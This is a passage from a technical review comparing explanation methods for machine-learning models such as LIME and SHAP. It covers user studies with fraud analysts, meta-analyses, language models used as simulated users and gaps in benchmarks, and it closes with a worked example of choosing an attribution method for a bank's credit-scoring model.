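Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) report the clearest reversal in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, in which they gave online workers two tasks. In one, workers said whether the model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the other, they had to detect faulty training data, in which the researchers had replaced the ages of 10 per cent of high earners with the average age of 38. Twenty people used each explanation on each task, and each person answered 15 practice questions and 15 test questions. The table shows the percentage of correct test answers. A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up one curve per feature, so it needs no separate explanation method.

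| Explanation | Effect of raising a feature | Faulty training data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 41.4 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 45.7 | 64.4 |
| None | 48.6 | 40.7 |

The first result agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, since a positive SHAP value doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output. In the second task, people saw scatter plots of the explanations for 1,000 predictions. The fault probably linked the age of 38 unusually strongly with high income, which would appear as a jump at that age in a plot of SHAP values.

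### Fraud analysts at work

Two studies tested explanations on the real task of reviewing online payments, with the same three professional analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree ensembles. The analysts first saw only the transactions, then also the model's fraud score, and finally an explanation as well. Half the payments were fraudulent.

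Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and increased the sample from 200 or 300 payments per condition to 500. They also added two dummy explanations, one listing random features and one listing irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

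The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the payment, because it brings fees and attracts more fraud. Blocking an honest customer counted as a loss of 0.8 times the payment, because some customers pay another way and most come back.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Revenue lost, 2022 (%) | Seconds, 2022 |
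|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| With score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| With score and LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| With score and random features | – | – | 82.7 | 9.0 | 56.3 |
| With score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2 | 9.7 | 62.2 |

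In 2021, analysts were less accurate when they saw the score, but adding any of the three explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not, even at their lenient 10 per cent level. In 2022, no explanation significantly changed accuracy or revenue compared with the score alone, and the dummy explanations did about as well as the real ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also made the analysts significantly slower.

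LIME had the highest accuracy in 2022 and the largest loss of revenue. These differences could be due to chance, but they show how a ranking can depend on the cost of each kind of error. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because approving every payment would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

Neither study could separate the effect of the explanations from that of the order in which the analysts saw them. In the 2022 study, the analysts saw SHAP first and the dummy explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations.

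### How often an explanation beats the prediction alone

The table counts each method in each setting as one comparison with people who had no explanation. For Hase and Bansal, it uses the results by type of data.

| Study | Measure | Comparisons | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Predicting the model | 10 | 1 |
| Colin and colleagues | Predicting the model | 18 | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Effect of a change, faulty data | 6 | 3 |
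| Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy of fraud decisions | 3 | 0 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost to wrong decisions | 3 | 0 |

Explanations won 10 of 40 comparisons, all in tasks about the model itself. They won none of the six comparisons that involved real decisions, but those six are based on three analysts at one company.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence...*, pooled 11 comparisons between decisions made with explained predictions and decisions made with predictions alone. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to 0.30. People given explained predictions did better than people without help by 0.59 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction. Results varied widely, and a new comparison with predictions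 alone would be expected to fall between −0.59 and 0.74. Some of the explanations were only figures for the model's confidence.

A larger meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 27 articles. Its comparison between predictions with explanations and predictions alone includes 7,706 participants. The additional gain from explanations was again small, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Performance did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example.

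This is the most direct evidence on whether one family is better than another for making decisions, and it does not show that any family is better. But an average can hide large differences between tasks. In Chen and colleagues' two tasks, LIME scored 28 points higher than SHAP in one and 19 points lower in the other, yet their averages differ by only 4 points.

### Predicting usefulness from scores and ratings

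Colin and colleagues found a weak and, if anything, negative relationship between their usefulness scores, which measure how well people do with an explanation method, and results on the deletion test, an automatic score. On huskies and leaves, the least useful methods were among the best at deletion. This suggests that researchers can't use the deletion test in place of user studies.

Colin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores in general don't predict usefulness, but the comparison in their main text uses only deletion. Another faithfulness score, infidelity, did better in Yeh and colleagues' experiment with pictures and captions. People in that experiment had to choose between two parts of an image, and the score was based on removing exactly those parts. Automatic scores may therefore predict usefulness better when the changes they make to the input match the user's question.

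People's ratings of explanations are also a poor guide to how much the explanations help them. Hase and Bansal's participants rated on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no relationship. The fraud analysts were sure of their decisions 36 per cent of the time with LIME and 24 per cent with the score alone, but their decisions were no better with LIME. They also rated the dummy explanations much lower than the real ones, even though the dummy explanations did no more harm.

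Success at forward simulation also may not predict whether the same explanations will help people with an actual task. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which it didn't.

### Sample size, expertise and over-reliance

Small samples limit what we can conclude from these studies about rankings. Suppose analysts are right 80 per cent of the time with one explanation and 85 per cent with another. A study needs roughly 900 decisions per explanation for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The larger fraud study had 500. Even 900 would be too few if three people made all the decisions, because one analyst's habits would affect hundreds of them.

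Online workers make larger samples affordable, but they may use explanations differently from experts. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice might not be the best for a specialist. Their leaf task used people with no training in botany, whereas a botanist might already know which details of a highlighted leaf matter.

A persuasive explanation can also make people's decisions more accurate without helping them judge the model. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. An officer who sees only the predictions follows 70 of the 80 correct ones and overrules 8 of the 20 wrong ones, for 78 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer follows every prediction and gets 80 right, but no longer catches any of the model's errors. Schemmer and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Reporting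 results separately for the model's correct and incorrect predictions would reveal this problem.

### Simulated users

Chen and colleagues' main proposal is to test explanations on a simulated user before recruiting people. They train a separate machine-learning model on the information a participant would see, including the explanation, and measure how often it answers new questions correctly. If even this model can't work out the answer from the explanation, people probably can't either.

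On the question about raising a feature, the simulated user was right 99.7 per cent of the time with LIME and 60 to 65 per cent with SHAP, GAM or no explanation. On the faulty data, it scored 100 per cent with SHAP and GAM and 76 per cent with LIME. The large gaps in both tasks match those found with people, but the small ones do not. In the first task, SHAP scored slightly above no explanation in the simulation but below it with people.

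Chen and colleagues also found the same order as Hase and Bansal on forward simulation, with LIME ahead of Anchor and Anchor ahead of no explanation. This match is weaker evidence because their simulated user was given an explanation for the input it was tested on. Hase and Bansal deliberately withheld that explanation from people in their forward simulation test. The human results that Chen and colleagues used for comparison also combine forward and counterfactual simulation.

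Language models can stand in for the user without special training. *ALMANACS* (2023) has one use explanations of another model's answers to predict that model's answers to different questions. *ConSim* (2025) does something similar for explanations based on high-level concepts, to approximate human studies rather than replace them.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports the broadest check against human results, adapting five published user studies for 14 language models that can also read images. The average correlation with the human results was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. However, three of the studies rank only three conditions, and half of all random orderings of three items have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one. A fourth study instead measures whether the models are less willing to follow more costly advice.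 The fifth ranks six ways of explaining a film recommendation, and its average correlation was 0.76.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a simulated ranking should hold when the language model's errors differ less between explanations than people's accuracy does. For example, a model that overestimates people's accuracy by 10 points with one explanation and by 12 with another will still rank the two correctly if the true gap is more than 2 points. In one of the five studies, which taught people about blood alcohol levels, average accuracy was 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 per cent in the three conditions. Neighbouring conditions are only 2.2 and 2.4 points apart, so overestimates that differed by 3 points could change the order. A language model can also be so good at a task that explanations don't help it, and Kenny and colleagues left one text task out of their main results because the models were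 already highly accurate without them.

None of the five studies compares one feature attribution method with another, so they provide no evidence that a language model could choose between SHAP and LIME. In another field, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested AI agents with people from four countries and concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for human ones. Chen and colleagues recommend using simulated users to decide which explanations to test on people, as do Kenny and colleagues.

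## Gaps in the comparative evidence and how to choose a method despite them

There is usually no published comparison that matches a given model, dataset and purpose. Klein and colleagues, who ran the LATEC image benchmark, listed 18 earlier studies and marked which of LATEC's 17 methods each one had tested. The median study compared five methods using two metrics, and two studies relied on visual inspection alone. Together the studies covered 85 of the 306 possible pairs of study and method, or 28 per cent. Only one study evaluated faithfulness, stability and complexity together. None tested Expected Gradients, the method Klein and colleagues went on to recommend.

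The range of models and data was also narrow. Duan and colleagues, who ran Meta-Rank, listed the datasets and networks used in 15 papers from 2014 to 2023. Twelve of the papers used ImageNet, and six of those used no other dataset. Six papers tested a single network, none tested more than three, and none tested a transformer. Only three papers tested whether rankings stay consistent.

Metrics, by contrast, are plentiful, and Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 in the 362 publications they reviewed before merging them into 41 groups. Tests against an answer key were proposed in 119 of the publications and removal tests in 75, while eight groups each come from a single publication. These figures count original proposals, so they don't show how often anyone uses a metric. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score, and Dembinsky and colleagues did not test how the metrics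 behave in practice.

### The size of a full comparison

A modest but complete comparison might cover 10 methods, 8 types of model, 20 datasets, 10 metrics and 3 tasks, such as dividing up a score, predicting the effect of a change and finding a faulty feature. Training each model from 5 random seeds would bring the total to 10 × 8 × 20 × 10 × 3 × 5 = 240,000 combinations and require 800 trained models.

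| Comparison | Methods | Pairs of model and dataset | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 10 | 160 | 240,000 |
| Klein and colleagues | 17 | 27 | 7,560 |
| Kowsar and colleagues | 11 | Up to 33 | Up to 2,178 |
| Selbæk and Hammer | 4 | Up to 88 | 2,000 |
| Duan and colleagues | 8 | 13 | 208 |

LATEC's total is about 3 per cent of the full design's 240,000 combinations, but that figure overstates its coverage because LATEC includes no repeated training runs and tests only images and three-dimensional shapes. Not all 240,000 combinations are needed. For example, gradient methods can't run on tree ensembles, and some metrics nearly duplicate others. But the full design leaves out the methods' own settings, and trying three baselines for each method would triple its size.

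### Why the gap persists

Most explainability research goes into new methods. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three major conferences. By this count, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, 17 per cent proposed a new metric and 11 per cent included a user study. The percentages are approximate, because the team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. Another review, cited in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, found that only 5 per cent of 381 papers focused explicitly on deeper evaluation.

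People who introduce a method usually also choose its competitors and the metrics. Eight of the 15 papers in Duan and colleagues' list introduced the eight methods in Meta-Rank. With this freedom, a method can win by luck. If five methods are equally good and ten metrics rank them independently, the chance that the author's own method comes first on at least one metric is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the figure, but authors can also choose among datasets and settings.

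Outsiders may be unable to detect such choices. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that quality scores consistently failed to reveal deliberate cherry-picking. The scores often varied more between random seeds than between honest and cherry-picked explanations, and cherry-picking could improve them. The paper suggests that auditors should instead check whether the explanations follow a published specification detailed enough to reproduce them.

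Results from different papers are hard to combine because the same name can stand for different calculations. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed 11 surveys and found this problem with the names of metrics. Settings differ as well. Klein and colleagues tuned each method by looking at its heatmaps. This avoids tuning a method to the metrics, but it may favour heatmaps that look plausible. (They did check that their five best methods kept performing well under other reasonable settings.)

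Users are spread just as widely across techniques. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 of whom had used feature attribution. Those 24 had used 16 techniques between them. When asked how they chose a method, 53 per cent of all respondents mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 47 per cent popularity, and 29 per cent rigorous research. Evidence about any one technique therefore helps only a few users, and many of them may not look for it.

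Gipiškis and Kurasova also found that few new metrics come with an analysis of how stable their results are. This problem is worse when methods are compared on only a few datasets. If a new method were only as good as an old one, it would still win on at least four of five datasets 19 per cent of the time by chance.

Results also go out of date when architectures change, and the method itself may become a different calculation. Klein and colleagues had to use a different LRP rule on transformers because the rules they used on convolutional networks don't preserve the prediction's total there. Earlier results for LRP on convolutional networks may therefore be of little use for judging LRP on transformers.

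Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that good methods may have to come before agreed standards, as they did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, the accuracy of its predictions, and that research on explanations has no equivalent. The conflicting rankings of explanation methods for images support this reply.

### Leaderboards and checklists

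A shared leaderboard fixes the data, models and metrics before anyone submits a method, which removes much of an author's freedom to choose a favourable test. Meta-Rank accepts new methods. Klein and colleagues have published their 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores, so other researchers can try a new metric without generating the heatmaps again. A leaderboard still covers only the cases its designers included, so gaps in the evidence remain.

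Merging many results into one list also means that adding a third method can change the order of two others. Suppose A beats B in 55 per cent of cases, so A ranks higher when the list contains only those two. Then C joins the list, tying with A but losing to B in 73 per cent of cases. If Meta-Rank's equations for turning win rates into scores are solved by least squares, B now scores higher than A, although nothing about A or B has changed. A user choosing between two methods should look at their direct comparison.

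Reporting checklists aim to make separate studies comparable. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items for any study that uses feature attributions:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Question | 1. the model and the output explained; 2. what counts as a feature, and any processing before display; 3. the baseline |
| Method | 4. how it treats absent features; 5. its path or sampling scheme; 6. which mathematical properties it has; 7. approximation error and random seeds |
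| Evidence | 8. a sanity check; 9. one faithfulness score and one stability score; 10. known failures that could apply |

Their example, a credit-risk model explained with TreeSHAP, shows how short such a report can be, but also that a completed checklist can leave questions unanswered. Item 9 is a stability score, yet the example gives only an infidelity of 0.012. That number is hard to judge, because an explanation that assigned zero to every feature would get the same score if the noise typically changed the predicted probability by 0.11. Including a dummy explanation's score for comparison would have made the number meaningful.

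Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a similar card for each new metric. The card includes a question about how a method could score well without being better. In their sample card for the deletion test, they treat a high score as good, although under the usual formula a good explanation has a small area under the curve. The template has no fields for the formula or for which direction is better, and adding them would prevent this kind of confusion. Cards and checklists make a comparison easier to repeat, but researchers still have to run the comparisons that are missing.

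### Selection guides

Kowsar and colleagues advise readers of their selection guide to verify its recommendations on their own model. This is sound advice, because the recommendations don't always follow from the results. For faithfulness on natural images with ResNet-50, they recommend SmoothGrad as "rank 1". SmoothGrad ranks first on that network across all image types, but on ImageNet alone, Grad-CAM ranks first.

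The guide also recommends occlusion on ResNet-50 when stability matters, because occlusion's sensitivity score on that model was zero, the best possible. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this score to the method's deterministic sliding window. But occlusion scored 0.467 on the vision transformer with the same window, so determinism can't be the whole reason.

Guides can conflict too. For a vision transformer on ordinary photographs, Kowsar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM, while Klein and colleagues suggest starting with Expected Gradients, which Kowsar's team didn't test. Guides are more reliable when their advice follows from how a method works. For example, Sarpong and Commey recommend TreeSHAP for tree ensembles because it computes exact Shapley values quickly, and no new benchmark will change that. Their recommendation is still useful only to someone who wants Shapley values.

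### Combining several explanations

If no method is clearly best, averaging several may seem safer than choosing one. Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested this in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, using ten attribution methods, two convolutional networks and four image datasets. Each method ranked patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the researchers merged the rankings by averaging or by one of four voting rules. They masked the top 20 patches and measured how well the network still classified the images. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, where lower scores are better.

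| Images | Best single method | Simple average | Voting, all ten methods | Voting, filtered methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Skin conditions | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.49 |

Simple averaging did worse than the best single method on both datasets, and so did voting with all ten methods on ImageNet. The voting rules assume that every ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking π*, with probability

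P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ × d(π, π*))

where d is the distance between two rankings and a larger γ means less noise. Large errors should therefore be much rarer than small ones. Nobody knows π*, so Xu and colleagues used the merged ranking in its place. They kept the smallest group of top explanations whose distances from it fitted the formula, and merging only those beat the best single method on this score.

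The voting rules also assume that the explanations are independent, but this mattered little. Training the networks on separate parts of the data made their explanations more independent without meaningfully changing the results.

The table makes the gain from filtering look more certain than it is. The filter keeps top explanations, so part of the improvement may come from dropping bad ones. The published results don't include a comparison with an equally small group of top explanations that fails the test. On a related score, which uses the network's own predictions instead of the true labels, the best single method still did best on ImageNet, with 0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43 (lower is better).

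A more basic problem is that methods that estimate different quantities have no common true ranking. For the bank's refused applicant, one method might give income 2 points per £1,000 and another −20 points relative to a typical applicant. Their average, −9, corresponds to neither quantity. Combining explanations makes more sense for repeated runs of one method, or for methods that estimate the same quantity.

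### Testing candidates on one's own model

Published rankings transfer unreliably to other models and data, so the most useful evidence is often a small test on the model in question. Dembinsky and colleagues separate metrics that work with a given model and its explanations, sometimes by altering the inputs, from those that change the model or need specially built data. Only the first kind measures the quality of explanations in the setting where people will use them. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend combining several such metrics, varying their settings and comparing the results with those for a random explanation.

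The metrics also need testing. Selbæk and Hammer tried several metrics on damaged explanations, and infidelity failed to detect shuffled explanations. A user can run the same check in a few minutes by shuffling the attributions, then discard any faithfulness score that doesn't get worse.

### A worked selection for one credit model

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with an ensemble of decision trees. The inputs are income, debt, years in the job and monthly repayments, which are closely correlated with debt. A refused applicant asks why they scored lower than other people.

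The bank first has to make this question exact. It decides to explain the raw score by comparing the applicant with 1,000 recent applicants and giving each feature points that add up to the difference in score. It also decides that the points should show what the model used, not what usually goes along with a low score.

That rules out several methods before any testing. The gradient and Integrated Gradients don't work on trees, and counterfactuals and global surrogates are meant for other questions. That leaves occlusion, the version of LIME that switches features on and off, and two versions of SHAP. Interventional SHAP fills in missing features from the reference applicants regardless of the known features, while conditional SHAP fills in values that are likely given those features.

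To check a method against a known answer, the bank writes two small trees by hand. One subtracts 20 points if income is below £40,000. The other subtracts 18 points if debt is above £8,000 and the applicant has been in the job for less than three years. The refused applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has two years in the job, so they lose 38 points. A reference applicant who earns £45,000, owes £5,000 and has five years in the job loses none. The bank wants joint effects divided equally, so the correct list is −20 for income, −9 for debt and −9 for years in the job.

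Occlusion gives −20, −18 and −18, which add up to −56, so the bank drops this method. Interventional SHAP gives the correct list. LIME does too if all altered copies have equal weight, but giving more weight to copies near the applicant moves the last two numbers towards −18.

A second check separates the two versions of SHAP. A single tree subtracts 18 points if debt is above £8,000, which is true of the applicant and of half the reference group. Repayments are enough to identify exactly who is above the limit, but the tree doesn't use them. Interventional SHAP gives debt −9 and repayments 0, while conditional SHAP gives each feature −4.5. The bank keeps the interventional version because it asked what the model used. Sarpong and Commey also recommend that version by default, and suggest discussing the conditional one when features are closely related, as they are here.

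The remaining candidates are interventional TreeSHAP and LIME with equal weights. They differ when a tree combines three or more features. If a 12-point penalty requires three conditions at once, SHAP gives each feature −4, while LIME gives each −3 and leaves 3 points unexplained. How much this matters depends on the real ensemble, so the bank applies both methods to 500 refused applicants and measures how far each list falls short of the gap. SHAP's list will match the gap exactly by design, which counts in its favour here because the bank decided to give the applicant a list that adds up.

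The bank should also draw new reference applicants and repeat the explanations. If the points for debt have a standard deviation of 15 across the reference group, averaging over 1,000 people leaves an error of about 0.5 points, and averaging over 100 leaves 1.5. With the smaller group, a one-point difference between two reasons would be too small to rank them. To test faithfulness, the bank can replace random groups of features with reference values and compare the actual change in score with the change each list implies. This test resembles how LIME fits its own model, so the bank uses it to check that both methods beat shuffled attributions, not to choose between them.

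Suppose the bank chooses TreeSHAP, and the two methods agree on the main reason for 430 of the 500 applicants. Its report should state that the main reason depended on the method in 14 per cent of cases, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. It should also show what happens with another reference group. Suppose the ensemble gives the refused applicant the same attributions as the old formula would:

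| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant (£40,000, £8,000 debt, five years) | −20 | −6 | −12 |
| Typical approved applicant (£42,000, £4,000 debt, six years) | −24 | −18 | −16 |

Income is the main reason in both comparisons, so the bank can name it in the refusal letter. Debt ranks third in one comparison and second in the other, so if the bank gives a second reason, it should also say whom it compared the applicant with.
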